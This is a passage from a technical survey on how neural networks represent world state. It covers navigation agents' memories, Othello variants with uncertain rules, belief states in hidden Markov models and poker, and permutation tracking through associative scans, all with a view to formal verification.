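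*Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) also studies a map that has to come from movement, but the network is recurrent and learns from rewards instead of predicting the next item. The agent moves through 3D models of real houses that it has never entered. It receives the position of a goal, its own position and heading relative to the start, and its previous action. It has no camera and no sensor for walls. At each step it can move forward 25 cm, turn 10° left or right, or stop, and it earns reward for getting closer to the goal and for stopping there.

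The blind agents reached the goal 95.1% of the time. An agent with a depth camera and different training data succeeded 94.0% of the time but took much shorter paths. Blind agents without memory almost always failed. To measure how far back the memory reaches, Wijmans and colleagues rebuilt it at each step from only the last $k$ observations. Performance improved until $k$ reached about 1,000, and an agent travels 89 metres on average in that many steps.

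A linear probe of the agents' memory identified with 98% accuracy whether the last action had ended in a collision, and ten of the memory's 3,072 numbers were enough for 96%. The layout of the house was harder to read. Wijmans and colleagues trained a separate network to draw a floor plan from the final memory, covering the area within 2.5 metres of the agent's path. They scored the plan by dividing the overlap between predicted and true floor space by the area covered by either. The average score was 32.5%, compared with 12.5% for the memory of an untrained agent moved along the same path.

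This is well above the baseline, but the decoded map is still far from accurate enough to support a proof. Some of the map also came from the decoder rather than the agent's memory. When an agent had followed one wall, the decoder often drew a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor. For agents with a depth camera, the trained memory did worse than the untrained one on the overlap score but better on another measure. A sighted agent may need to remember less because it can look again.

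### Giving one agent's memory to another

The memory transplant avoids drawing a map at all:

1. An agent travels from a start $S$ to a target $T$.
2. A second blind agent starts at $S$ with the first agent's final memory in place of an empty one.
3. The second agent travels to $T$, or in another version from $T$ back to $S$.

Path efficiency, which compares the length of the path with the shortest possible one and counts failures as zero, rose from 62.9% for the first agents to 85.0% for the second. Only about 13 points of this 22-point rise can be attributed to what the memory contained. Second agents that started with an empty memory, or with one from an untrained agent, scored about 13 points lower than those with a real one, but still higher than the first agents.

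The second agent cut detours out of the first agent's route and sometimes crossed floor that the first agent had never visited. The memory helped equally in both directions. A stored list of turns would not easily explain these results.

However, Wijmans and colleagues trained the second agent to use such memories, so it acts as a powerful decoder that outputs a route. The transplant therefore shows that the memory contains useful spatial information, but not that the first agent uses it in the same way. It would be stronger evidence of use if moving one wall in the first agent's memory made that agent walk around the wall's new position.

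Later studies found similar records in other recurrent agents. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) decoded an agent's position relative to its origin 50 to 100 steps into the past and future. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026), a drone's memory held information no longer in its current observation. Li and Liu (2025), in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, trained an agent that sees only a 3 × 3 patch of a 10 × 10 maze. When they disturbed the parts of its memory most closely related to its behaviour, its paths became twice as long and it succeeded half as often. This is evidence that the agent needs those parts, but an edit that sent the agent along a predicted new route would be more informative.

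### An update by construction

Only experiments can tell whether a transformer updates a state or computes a new one each time, but a recurrent network updates its state by design. The blind agents use an LSTM, a common recurrent network whose memory consists of two sets of vectors, $h$ and $c$. With $o_t$ for the current input,

$$(h_t, c_t) = \mathrm{LSTM}(o_t, (h_{t-1}, c_{t-1})).$$

The past can affect later actions only through $(h_t, c_t)$, so the full memory is a sufficient state with an exact transition function. No experiment is needed to establish either property.

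But this state consists of 3,072 continuous numbers, so it has far too many possible values to enumerate. A map decoded from it is much smaller but, like the partial records of the lift, may be insufficient or lack a transition function.

The agents also forget parts of their path. When Wijmans and colleagues decoded past positions from the agents' memory, the errors were larger for excursions, in which an agent had wandered off and come back. Forgetting dead ends helps an agent reach its goal, but a property such as "the agent never enters the same dead end twice" depends on knowing which ones it has visited.

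In a further experiment that bears on the transition condition, Wijmans and colleagues trained second agents that received a memory but no position readings, so the agents had to work out where they were from their own actions. These agents often completed trips of up to five metres. The stored map can therefore support navigation without outside corrections, but only over short distances.

### Grid walkers

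*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) compares the two architectures on a problem small enough to solve exactly. A walker starts at the centre of a grid and takes 20 random steps, under the condition that it must finish at a given point. Networks receive up to eight steps and predict the next one. Its position $(x, y)$ and the number of steps $t$ so far are a sufficient state. If the walker has to return to the centre and has $\tau$ steps left, the probability of the next step is

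$$P = \tfrac14\left(1-\frac{u}{\tau}\,\Delta u\right)\left(1-\frac{v}{\tau}\,\Delta v\right),$$

where $u = x+y$, $v = x-y$, and $\Delta u$ and $\Delta v$ are the changes of $+1$ or $-1$ that the step makes to them. A walker two squares to the right of the centre goes left with probability 31% if it has 18 steps left, and with certainty if it has two.

The transformers compute the position in a remarkably simple way. The first attention layer gives all earlier steps nearly equal weight. Each step contributes a vector $a$ for its direction, and opposite directions have opposite vectors, so the average is proportional to the walker's displacement divided by $t$:

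$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} a_{c_i} \approx A\,\frac{(x_t, y_t)}{t}.$$

Here $c_i$ is the $i$th step and $A$ is a fixed linear map. A separate signal encodes $t$. The network computes each position by averaging over the list of steps so far, rather than by updating the previous position. The positions before and after a step are still consistent because their lists differ by only that step. A proof could use this identity directly if it also bounds how far the attention weights are from equal. This method works only because the order of the steps doesn't matter here, whereas order does matter for Othello moves and permutations.

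The study also tested whether the transformers keep distinctions that the next step doesn't require. In one version, obstacles leave only up and down open at three different squares. The next step has the same probabilities at all three, but the steps after it differ. The activations just after attention still separated these squares. Position and time accounted for 86 to 99% of the variation in these activations, and their layout was nearly the same in well-trained networks for different endpoints.

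The next MLP rearranged the activations according to the probabilities of the next step. In one-layer networks for the version with obstacles, a linear fit between activations and position and time explained 84 to 91% of the variation before the MLP and only 8 to 75% after it. The network thus holds a state that is enough to predict the whole future before the MLP, and a coarser summary after it. A verifier who read only the final activations might wrongly conclude that the network had merged the squares.

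The researchers trained 60 recurrent networks on the same walks, and most predicted about as well as the transformers. Probes could read position and time from these networks too, but position and time accounted for only 48 to 79% of the variation in their memories. The recurrent networks have the update that a formal model needs but mix the state with other information, whereas the transformers isolate the state but recompute it at every step.

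### Objects that keep moving out of view

An update rule built into a network may not be the right one. McMillen and Yilmaz (2026), in *Grid or Nodes?*, studied FloWM, a network that predicts camera images in a room of sliding blocks. Its memory consists of five copies of a grid of features around the camera. One copy stays still, and the other four each shift one cell per step in a different direction. When a block leaves the view, its features should keep moving with it in the copy that matches its motion.

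After 70 images, FloWM had to predict the next 70 steps from the camera's movements alone. A convolutional probe with access to the whole grid found the exact cell of 89% of the blocks out of view, while a linear probe that read each cell separately found 66%. For blocks in view, the two probes scored almost the same. Either the memory spreads hidden blocks over several cells, or the convolutional probe computes part of their position itself. A formal model that took the convolutional probe's reading as its state would have to include the probe's computation.

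McMillen and Yilmaz then let some blocks move diagonally, which none of the five copies can express. FloWM found 4% of these blocks, and 11% after further training on such motion. For comparison, they used a tracker that stores each block's position and velocity as numbers and updates them by a known rule. Without any change, it found 93% of the diagonal blocks. The tracker had an easier task, because the simulator gave it the blocks' approximate positions while they were in view, while FloWM had only images. The tracker found only 5% of blocks that moved two cells per step, but 94% after the researchers added that speed to its list of permitted speeds. FloWM would need 25 copies of its grid to cover the same motions with built-in shifts.

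## Mixed Othello rules and poker: when the state is uncertain

In the board games and on the street map, the prefix determined the true state. A list of Othello moves leads to exactly one board, as long as the rules are given. Several possible true states can fit the same prefix and allow different continuations if the prefix leaves the rules open, or if part of the state is hidden, like an opponent's cards in poker. No single board or deal is then a sufficient state, but the prefix still determines a belief state, a probability distribution over the possible true states that fit the observations.

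### One prefix, two boards

*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) introduces variants of Othello that make the rules uncertain. One of them, NoMidFlip, has the same starting position and the same rule for legal moves as the ordinary game, which the paper calls Classic, but a move turns over only the two outermost discs of an enclosed line. If a move encloses four discs in a row, all four are turned over in Classic and only the outer two in NoMidFlip. From then on, the same sequence of moves leads to different boards in the two games.

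Suppose a program tosses a fair coin to choose the game and then plays random legal moves. If $V_k(g)$ is the set of legal moves in game $g$ just before the $k$th move, Bayes' theorem gives the probability of each game after a prefix $s$ that is legal in both:

$$P(g \mid s) \propto P(g)\prod_k \frac{1}{|V_k(g)|}.$$

To take invented numbers, let both games allow equally many moves at every turn except the last, when Classic allowed 8 and NoMidFlip 12. The last move was then more probable under Classic, in the ratio 1/8 to 1/12, so the probabilities of the two games are 0.6 and 0.4. Let Classic now allow 6 moves and NoMidFlip 8, with 5 in common. The best possible prediction is a mixture:

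| Next move | How many | Probability of each | Probability of Classic afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal in both games | 5 | 0.6/6 + 0.4/8 = 0.15 | 0.67 |
| Legal only in Classic | 1 | 0.6/6 = 0.10 | 1 |
| Legal only in NoMidFlip | 3 | 0.4/8 = 0.05 | 0 |

The belief state consists of the two boards and the probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. It determines the mixture, and the last column shows that it has a transition function. The Classic board alone would leave out three of the nine possible moves.

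In this example, if the coin chose Classic, even a perfect predictor gives 15% of its probability to moves that Classic forbids. A network that samples its moves can therefore be sound only in the sense that every move is legal in some game consistent with the prefix. A perfect predictor that always plays its most probable move picks a move legal in both games whenever one exists, because such a move always has a higher probability than one legal in only one game.

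### Networks trained on pairs of games

The other two variants are DelFlank and Iago. DelFlank starts from a more spread-out position, lets players place a disc next to any of their own, and removes enclosed discs from the board. Iago is Classic with the tokens for the squares shuffled. Chawla and colleagues trained transformers of the same size as Li and colleagues' network on each game alone and on four pairs, with 20 million games from each. They scored the networks by

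$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)}{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,U)},$$

where $P$ is the ideal mixture, $Q$ the network's prediction, $U$ a uniform guess and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ a measure of how far one distribution is from another. A perfect network scores 1 and a uniform guess 0. Every network scored at least 0.98 on each game in its training data.

Each game had its own linear probes, trained with the "mine", "yours" and "empty" labels from the single-game work. Editing the board during one game with directions from the other game's probe worked nearly as well as using the matching probe. This is unsurprising for Classic and NoMidFlip, whose probe directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 in the early and late layers. But the edits also worked between Classic and DelFlank, where the similarity was only about 0.67.

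The result is good evidence that the network uses overlapping codes for the two boards, but it doesn't establish that the codes are the same. Editing along a direction with a cosine of 0.67 to the correct one still moves the activations about two thirds as far along the correct direction. The edits were also strong, because they changed all eight layers at once, which Chawla and colleagues say may be more than necessary.

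For Iago, the raw similarity to Classic was 0.03, no better than chance. Rotating one probe's directions in each layer raised it to 0.98. The same procedure brought random directions to 0.68, because a rotation has a lot of freedom when fitting 192 directions in a space of 512 dimensions. A stronger test used one rotation for all layers, fitted to the activations themselves. The researchers gave the network a Classic game, rotated the activations at a single layer and scored the output as a prediction of the corresponding Iago moves. The score, $\alpha$, was −2.9 without the rotation, far worse than guessing, but nearly perfect when the rotation was applied at any of the first seven layers. At the eighth layer, the rotation came too late, and the score fell as the game went on.

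A verifier could therefore reuse a Classic decoder for Iago by applying the rotation, but it would first have to find out which game the network is processing. Without the rotation, the decoder would return a meaningless board.

### How the network chooses between rules

After a prefix that is legal in both Classic and NoMidFlip, the network must combine the legal moves of both games. It uses almost the same directions for a square in both games if the square's state rarely differs between the games, and less similar directions if it often does. In the last layer, the probability that the state differs explained 95% of the variation in how much the directions differed.

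The network also represents which game is more likely. From the fifth layer on, a linear probe recovered the true probability of each game with about 90% fidelity, defined as one minus the gap between the decoded and true probabilities. In the first four layers, the probe did no better than one given only the list of moves.

Chawla and colleagues traced this record to the MLP in layer 4, one attention head in layer 5 and the MLP in layer 5. The layer-4 MLP writes a strong signal for squares on which the two boards differ and almost none for the others. To test whether these components determine which rules the network follows, the researchers pushed their outputs towards one game on prefixes legal in both. They then measured how the network split its probability between moves legal only in Classic and moves legal only in NoMidFlip. Classic's share was 0.48 without an edit, 0.68 after a push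 towards Classic and 0.01 after a push towards NoMidFlip. The same edit to another head in layer 5 had no effect. The three components therefore influence which rules the network follows, but pushing them towards NoMidFlip had a larger effect than pushing them towards Classic.

A simpler edit along the game direction at layer 5 also made NoMidFlip moves more probable, but it hardly changed how accurately probes decoded the NoMidFlip board, even on the disputed squares. Since the network's moves can change while the decoded board barely changes, the rules in play must be a separate variable that affects the output, and a state containing only the board omits that variable.

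The network tracks this variable less exactly than the formula does. A move that is legal only in Classic should immediately reduce the probability of NoMidFlip to zero. The decoded probability dropped most reliably in layers 5 and 6, but less reliably in longer games. The NoMidFlip probes also became less accurate on disputed squares as the game went on.

With Classic and DelFlank, the network behaves differently. DelFlank allows so many more moves that a random DelFlank game soon becomes illegal in Classic. Of 20 million training games, Chawla and colleagues expect about 19,500 to fit both sets of rules at move 5, about 19 at move 10 and at most one after move 12. A longer prefix that fits both is almost certainly from a Classic game, and the network treats it as one. On such prefixes, layer-5 probes read the Classic board with about 99% accuracy and the DelFlank board with only 67%. Pushing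 the activations towards DelFlank at layer 2 raised the DelFlank accuracy to 77%, but pushing them at layer 5 had almost no effect on the network's moves.

Dropping DelFlank is sensible for prediction but risky for soundness. An opponent could play twenty moves that are legal in both games and then one that is legal only in DelFlank. Predicting the next legal moves would then require the DelFlank board, which the network had mostly stopped tracking.

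### Belief states inside networks

The theory behind these results comes from work on hidden Markov models, processes that move at random among hidden states and emit a token at each step. A mixed Othello game is an example, with the game and its board as the hidden state. Let $\eta$ be the row of probabilities for the hidden states, and let $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ be the probability that the process in state $i$ emits the token $x$ and moves to state $j$. After the token $x$, the new belief is

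$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so that the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. The old belief and the token determine the new belief, and the belief determines the probability of every continuation. In theory, then, a belief state satisfies both the transition and the sufficiency conditions.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on such processes in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. One process had three hidden states, so each belief is a point in a triangle, and the possible beliefs form a fractal. A linear map from the 64 numbers in the last layer's vector reproduced this fractal closely. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the pattern disappeared.

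Another process emits two random bits and then a third that depends on whether they differ. Many of its 36 belief states give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for later ones. The transformer represented these states differently. Distances between the true beliefs explained 95% of the variation in distances between their representations, whereas distances between next-token predictions explained 31%. However, the linear map recovered the full belief only from the vectors of all layers together, so a verifier who probed one layer at a time would have missed it.

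That study showed that the beliefs can be read from the network, and later work tested whether networks use them. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in Feedback*, trained transformers on the joint output of two small automata that respond to each other. They replaced the network's belief about one automaton with a belief from another sequence. In their main example, this moved the output about 98% of the way to the correct prediction for the altered belief. But in one pair of automata, the edit left the output 41% further from the target than it was without the edit, and they could not explain why. They also found that directions from a trained probe sometimes had little effect on the output, as in the taxi networks. Their edits worked only after they fitted a map from beliefs to activations instead of from activations to beliefs.

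It also matters whether a network stores its beliefs about several things jointly or separately. In *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026), five hidden processes ran in parallel. A full joint belief needs 242 dimensions, but separate beliefs about each process need only 10. The network used about 11. Storing the beliefs separately loses no information when the processes are independent given the tokens. When the researchers replaced 20% of the tokens with random ones, the beliefs became correlated, yet the network still settled close to the separate form.

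For the mixed Othello games, the state would need a joint belief about the game and the disc owners, rather than a separate belief about each. Suppose the two games are equally likely, and a disc is "mine" under Classic and "yours" under NoMidFlip. One probe would give a 50% chance of each game and another a 50% chance of each owner. These readings don't show which owner goes with which game, and the legal moves depend on that pairing.

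Large language models also form belief states for processes that appear only in a prompt. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open-weight models long sequences from 40 hidden Markov models. At the best layer, linear probes explained between 83% and 99% of the variation in the ideal beliefs, and editing in a different belief shifted the predictions accordingly. Since a belief determines the next-token probabilities, the edits may have worked only by changing those, so they don't establish that the models use the rest of the belief for later predictions. The researchers had also selected processes that the models could predict well.

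Results are much weaker on more natural data. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had a language model write ordinary text while a hidden variable with eight values influenced each word. A small transformer trained on this text identified the current value 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer with full access to the process.

### Hidden cards in poker

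Poker has far more hidden states than these processes. In six-player Texas Hold'em, each player receives two private cards. For a player who has seen only their own two cards, there are about $10^{15}$ possible deals to the five opponents. No network of ordinary size could store a separate probability for each deal.

Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Beliefs*, trained a GPT-2-style network on over two million simulated poker hands. The simulated players chose actions based on their estimated chances of winning and randomly assigned playing styles. In training, the network filled in tokens missing from the record of a hand. Linear probes identified the rank of a player's hand, such as a pair or three of a kind, with about 80% accuracy, and two-layer probes with about 98%.

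The player's own cards and the shared cards determine the rank of a hand, so the rank isn't a belief. The probes worked best in the first layers, where the network has done little processing, and Kamel and colleagues report no comparison with an untrained network. The two-layer probe may therefore have computed much of the rank itself from the cards.

Equity, a player's estimated chance of winning, is a better test of belief. Kamel and colleagues hid the opponents' cards and trained a two-layer probe to predict equity. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.59 with the simulated values, which corresponds to about 35% of the variance. Even a perfect prediction of equity would not recover the belief state, because very different beliefs about the opponents' cards can give the same chance of winning. The researchers did not decode the opponents' possible cards. They describe editing the decoded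 beliefs as part of their programme but report no results from such edits, so it remains unknown whether the network uses the information the probes read.

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) prompted three open-weight language models to play a simplified poker game in which each of three players holds one private card. Linear probes predicted an opponent's card significantly better than guessing the most common one. The researchers then pushed the activations towards a higher card and checked whether the model's actions moved closer to those it chose when the opponent really held one. For gpt-oss-20B, they did so in only about half of the trials, which is no better than chance. The decoded beliefs also became less consistent with Bayes' theorem during a hand. By the third turn, the correlation between their changes and the correct ones had fallen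 below half its initial value. These were general language models, so a network trained on poker might do better.

### What a checker needs to track

*Modeling Uncertainty* (2025) describes two ways to represent a belief in a game with hidden information. The first is the set of all states that fit the observations. The second adds estimates of how likely each hidden piece, such as a face-down card, is to have each possible identity. Depending on the property being checked, a checker may need only the set, or it may also need the probabilities.

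For legal-move soundness in a mixed game, the set is enough to determine which moves are legal. For each game, the formal state would hold either a board or a mark showing that the moves have ruled that game out. With two games, this allows at most $(3^{64}+1)^2 \approx 10^{61}$ states. Although every run follows one set of rules, storing only the actual game and its board is enough only once the prefix has ruled out the other game. Before then, it determines which moves are legal in the actual game but not which moves the network allows, since the network doesn't receive the name of the game.

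The probabilities can also affect whether the network allows a move. If the probability of NoMidFlip in the numerical example fell to 0.04, each move legal only in that game would have a probability of 0.04/8 = 0.005. This is below Vafa and colleagues' threshold of 0.01, so the move would no longer count as allowed. Two prefixes can lead to the same pair of boards with different probabilities, so even a perfect predictor can allow different moves after them. A verifier can add the probability of each game to the state, or keep only the boards and include every move that the network would allow for some probabilities of the two games. The second choice is safe but may produce false alarms.

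Exact probabilities make the search harder, because a belief can take infinitely many values even with three hidden states. A checker would have to group these values into ranges, such as 0.6 to 0.7, and account for every belief within a range. Properties about how often something happens require probabilistic model checking, which computes the chance of an event over all runs.

In poker, hidden cards matter for only some properties. Whether a player may raise depends on the bets and the remaining chips, which everyone can see, so a proof that a network makes only legal bets could ignore the opponents' cards. A proof that it rarely calls a bet with a losing hand would have to account for them.

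The output of a probe trained for one fixed board doesn't show that a second board is possible. On long prefixes that fit both Classic and DelFlank, the Classic probe is right on about 99% of squares. Testing it on more Classic games wouldn't reveal the gap. The verifier would have to test prefixes that fit both games, followed by moves that are legal in only one.

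## Permutations: tracking a state without stepping through it

A shuffled row of objects has no hidden parts, and every move is legal. The state is the current order, so three objects have six states and five have 120. Researchers give a network a list of rearrangements and train it to output the order after each one. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) point out in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* that simulating any finite automaton can be recast as tracking five shuffled objects.

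### Four swaps, worked out twice

Suppose five objects start in alphabetical order and a program makes four swaps.

| Swap | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| 1. Positions 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2. Positions 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| 3. Positions 3 and 5 | B C E D A |
| 4. Positions 1 and 3 | E C B D A |

Each row of the table depends on the one above, but we can instead combine the moves first and apply the result to the objects at the end. We write a rearrangement as a list of the objects' old positions, in their new order. Swaps 1 and 2 together are then (2, 3, 1, 4, 5), and swaps 3 and 4 together are (5, 2, 1, 4, 3). To combine the two pairs, we take the fifth, second, first, fourth and third entries of the first list, which gives (5, 3, 2, 4, 1). Applying this to A B C D E produces E C B D A, the same order as before.

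The method works because composition is associative:

$$((a_1a_2)a_3)a_4 = (a_1a_2)(a_3a_4).$$

The swaps can be grouped in any way as long as their order stays the same. *Dynamical Memory Transformer* (2026) notes that this is true of such calculations in general. Making swap 2 before swap 1 gives C A B D E instead of B C A D E.

Both pairs can be worked out at the same time, so four moves take two rounds. A hundred moves take seven, because $2^7 = 128$. Computer scientists call this an associative scan. A transformer can run one at every position at once, with one round per layer. In the version that Li, Guo and Andreas describe, each layer joins two neighbouring blocks of moves. With $c_l(t)$ for the combined move stored at position $t$ after layer $l$,

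$$c_l(t) = c_{l-1}\big(t-2^{l-1}\big)\; c_{l-1}(t).$$

The result covers the last $2^l$ moves, or all of them if there are fewer.

### Shortcuts to automata

The theory came before the experiments on trained networks. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) defines a shortcut as a network that simulates an automaton with far fewer layers than there are moves. It proves that a transformer can simulate $T$ moves of any finite automaton with depth proportional to $\log T$. The construction is the scan above, with vectors whose size is proportional to the number of states.

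Some automata can be tracked with a fixed number of layers, whatever the sequence length. Permutations of three objects are an example, because the order depends on two running counts, one of swaps modulo 2 and one of rotations modulo 3. For five objects, no such solution of reasonable width exists unless TC⁰ and NC¹, two classes of circuits that most theorists believe to be different, are the same.

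A proof that a solution exists doesn't mean that training will find it, so Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 moves. With enough layers, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on every automaton, including the one for five objects, although training was unstable.

The solutions were fragile outside the training distribution. One automaton tracks only whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. Accuracy fell when the share of 1s in the test sequences moved away from the half used in training. The network probably adds up all the 1s and then converts the total to odd or even, which fails for totals that were rare in training. Its accuracy therefore depends on the total, which isn't part of the true state. Accuracy also dropped on longer sequences, while an LSTM stayed perfectly accurate in both tests.

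### The scan and the parity shortcut

Li, Guo and Andreas wanted to know which algorithm trained networks actually use. They worked mainly with Pythia-160M, a 12-layer pretrained language model. For each task, they generated a million sequences of 100 rearrangements, setting aside a tenth for analysis.

Their main test changes the first move of a sequence, runs the network on the changed version, and pastes in activations from the original run at one layer, for every position up to some position $t$. If the original answer comes back, the pasted stretch still held what the answer needed from the first move. Different algorithms carry that information towards the end at different speeds. For a sequence of eight moves, it should have reached these positions:

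| Algorithm | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move per layer | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Associative scan | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| All moves at once | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The trained networks matched the scan: the required stretch grew exponentially from layer to layer. None showed the pattern for one move per layer, which is unsurprising because that method could have covered only about 12 of the 100 moves. The absence of the third pattern is more surprising, since a fixed number of layers is enough to track three objects.

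Some networks combined the scan with a shortcut based on parity. Every rearrangement is equivalent to either an odd or an even number of swaps. With $\epsilon(a_i) = 1$ for an odd move and 0 for an even one, the parity of the state is

$$\epsilon(s_t) = \sum_{i \le t} \epsilon(a_i) \bmod 2.$$

The order of the moves doesn't affect this sum, so a network can compute it in a few early layers. The sum rules out half of the possible arrangements, leaving 60 of 120 or three of six, and a scan then finds the correct one among those.

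To separate the two mechanisms, Li, Guo and Andreas sorted their changed sequences by whether the change also altered the final parity. When parity stayed the same, all the networks showed the scan pattern. When it changed, the pure-scan networks still did, but in the shortcut networks the parity information had reached the end of the sequence by about layers 3 to 5. Pasting in a shorter stretch after that point restored part of the original answer with the wrong parity. Probes could also read parity from the early layers of the shortcut networks, but in the pure-scan networks they could read it only from the last layer or not at all. The researchers caution that these patterns are necessary for each algorithm but don't prove that a network implements it exactly.

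Both kinds of network are nearly perfect up to about the training length and then fail abruptly. In shortcut networks, parity stays correct on longer sequences than the full order does, so the scan for the remaining information fails first. Pure-scan networks generally stay accurate on longer sequences, and their parity and order fail together. In another experiment, five networks trained on gradually longer sequences all solved 25 moves, but only the two pure-scan networks also solved 50 without training at that length. Depth is unlikely to be the limit, because twelve rounds of doubling would in principle cover 4,096 moves.

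A network's architecture and initial weights mostly determine which mechanism it learns, though sometimes the order of the training data alone determines it. Training on parity first reliably produced the shortcut. A verifier therefore can't assume that a proof for one network carries over to another with the same architecture and training sequences.

### Correct states without a step between them

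In an ideal scan, the network computes the order after 99 moves by combining the order after 35 with the product of moves 36 to 99. It computes the order after 100 moves by combining the order after 36 with the product of moves 37 to 100. A probe can read both orders correctly, and the order after 100 will follow from the order after 99 by the rules, but the network never uses one to compute the other.

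Accurate readings at every position are therefore no evidence of an internal update, so the transition function needs separate tests. One test applies each move to the decoded order and compares the result with the next decoded order, especially on long sequences, where readings go wrong. Another overwrites the order at position 99 and checks whether the order at position 100 changes to match. In an ideal scan, the order at position 100 wouldn't change, but it would if the order at position 36 were overwritten before the last round of combination.

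A proof would make more sense layer by layer than move by move. The verifier would assume that one layer correctly represents the rearrangement produced by each block of moves, then show that the next layer combines these rearrangements correctly. With five objects there are only $120^2 = 14{,}400$ pairs of rearrangements to combine, but each rearrangement corresponds to a range of activation vectors, and the proof would have to cover all of them.

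During training, all these networks received the correct order after every move. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) turned the task into Python traces in which variables are shuffled, and found that transformers need this dense supervision to solve it. Language models trained on ordinary text may not form a complete state at all. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026), Tang, Zhao and colleagues gave models descriptions of seven boxes, followed by instructions to add, remove or move objects. Just before CodeLlama-13B named the contents of one box, linear probes identified which of the mentioned objects were in that box with nearly 90% accuracy, against 50% by chance. Probes for the location of every mentioned object stayed below 30%, against about 12% by chance. The model apparently collects the relevant facts only once it is clear which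 box is being asked about.

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, found something similar when a prompt swaps the contents of two boxes. The Gemma and Llama models they studied keep the original pairings and apply the swap when they look up the answer, so a correct answer about one box is weak evidence that the model holds the new contents of every box.

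### Writing the state down

A transformer can acquire a real step if it writes each state out as a token before computing the next. This is a chain of thought, in which a model generates intermediate results and then uses them as input. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, trained GPT-2-style networks on prompts that list all the moves $m_1, \dots, m_n$ and then the states so far. The network has to produce

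$$q_i = \delta(q_{i-1}, m_i).$$

Their hardest task uses the 60 orders of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce.

Interventions located the step mainly in the late-layer MLPs, at the position of the previous state. Attention supplies the current move, and the last MLP alone accounts for 72% of the increase in the score of the correct next state. Zhang and colleagues also found that combinations of move and previous state activated almost the same neurons when they led to the same next state, and almost entirely different neurons when they led to different ones. Although each training sequence drew its moves from a single group, such as rearrangements that rotate three objects, the networks remained perfect on sequences that mixed the groups, but an LSTM did not.

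Errors planted in the written states give more direct evidence that the network computes each state from the one before. A wrong state earlier in the chain had almost no effect, but a wrong *previous* state cut accuracy to 1.7%. But guessing among 60 states would also be right 1.7% of the time, so we can't tell from accuracy alone whether the network correctly updated the wrong state or failed completely. Checking whether the output equals $\delta(\tilde q_{i-1}, m_i)$, where $\tilde q_{i-1}$ is the planted state, would distinguish the two.

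Training on chains with such errors raised the accuracy to 89.6%, but this robustness makes the network harder to verify. The network now recovers the true state from activations at an earlier position, so the written state no longer determines what comes next.

The step also fails on long sequences. In a model trained on up to 20 moves, accuracy fell from 99% at 20 moves to 53% at 23 and zero at 30, while an LSTM stayed perfect. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect such failures. Under an idealised model of learning, with a fixed vocabulary and standard position encodings, chains of thought that generalise to longer inputs can solve only problems in TC⁰, which probably excludes tracking five objects. One difficulty is finding the right item in a long list. Giving each item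 its own marker token, and recording changes of value instead of just values, improved generalisation on permutation tasks, but the marker vocabulary has to grow with the length of the problem.

### Predicting the next activation

Teoh and colleagues build the step into training instead of the text. In next-latent prediction, a small companion network $p_\psi$ receives the transformer's final-layer vector $h_t$ and the next token $X_{t+1}$, and has to predict $h_{t+1}$. It can also run on its own predictions for $d$ steps, producing $\hat h_{t+1}, \dots, \hat h_{t+d}$. The training objective is

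$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{token}} + \lambda_h \mathcal L_h + \lambda_{\mathrm{KL}} \mathcal L_{\mathrm{KL}},$$

with

$$\mathcal L_{\text{token}} = \mathbb E_t\big[-\log p_\theta(X_{t+1}\mid h_t)\big],$$

$$\mathcal L_h = \mathbb E_t\Big[\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^d \mathrm{SmoothL1}\big(\mathrm{sg}[h_{t+i}],\, \hat h_{t+i}\big)\Big],$$

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{KL}} = \mathbb E_t\Big[\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^d D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid \mathrm{sg}[h_{t+i}])\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid \hat h_{t+i})\big)\Big].$$

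The first term is the ordinary next-token loss. The second penalises the distance between predicted and actual vectors, and the third penalises differences between the token predictions made from them. The operator $\mathrm{sg}$ keeps the actual vector fixed as a target, so that the transformer can't reduce the error by making all its vectors alike. The third term trains only the companion network.

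If both the token predictions and the vector predictions are exact, $h_t$ is a belief state. From $h_t$ one can predict the next token, use that token to obtain $h_{t+1}$, and continue to the end of the sequence, so $h_t$ must contain all the information relevant to predicting future tokens. But the theorem doesn't guarantee a small set of states. A vector that stored the complete list of moves would also meet its conditions, with a transition function that adds each new move to the list. Only the limited size of the vector and the simplicity of the companion network discourage this.

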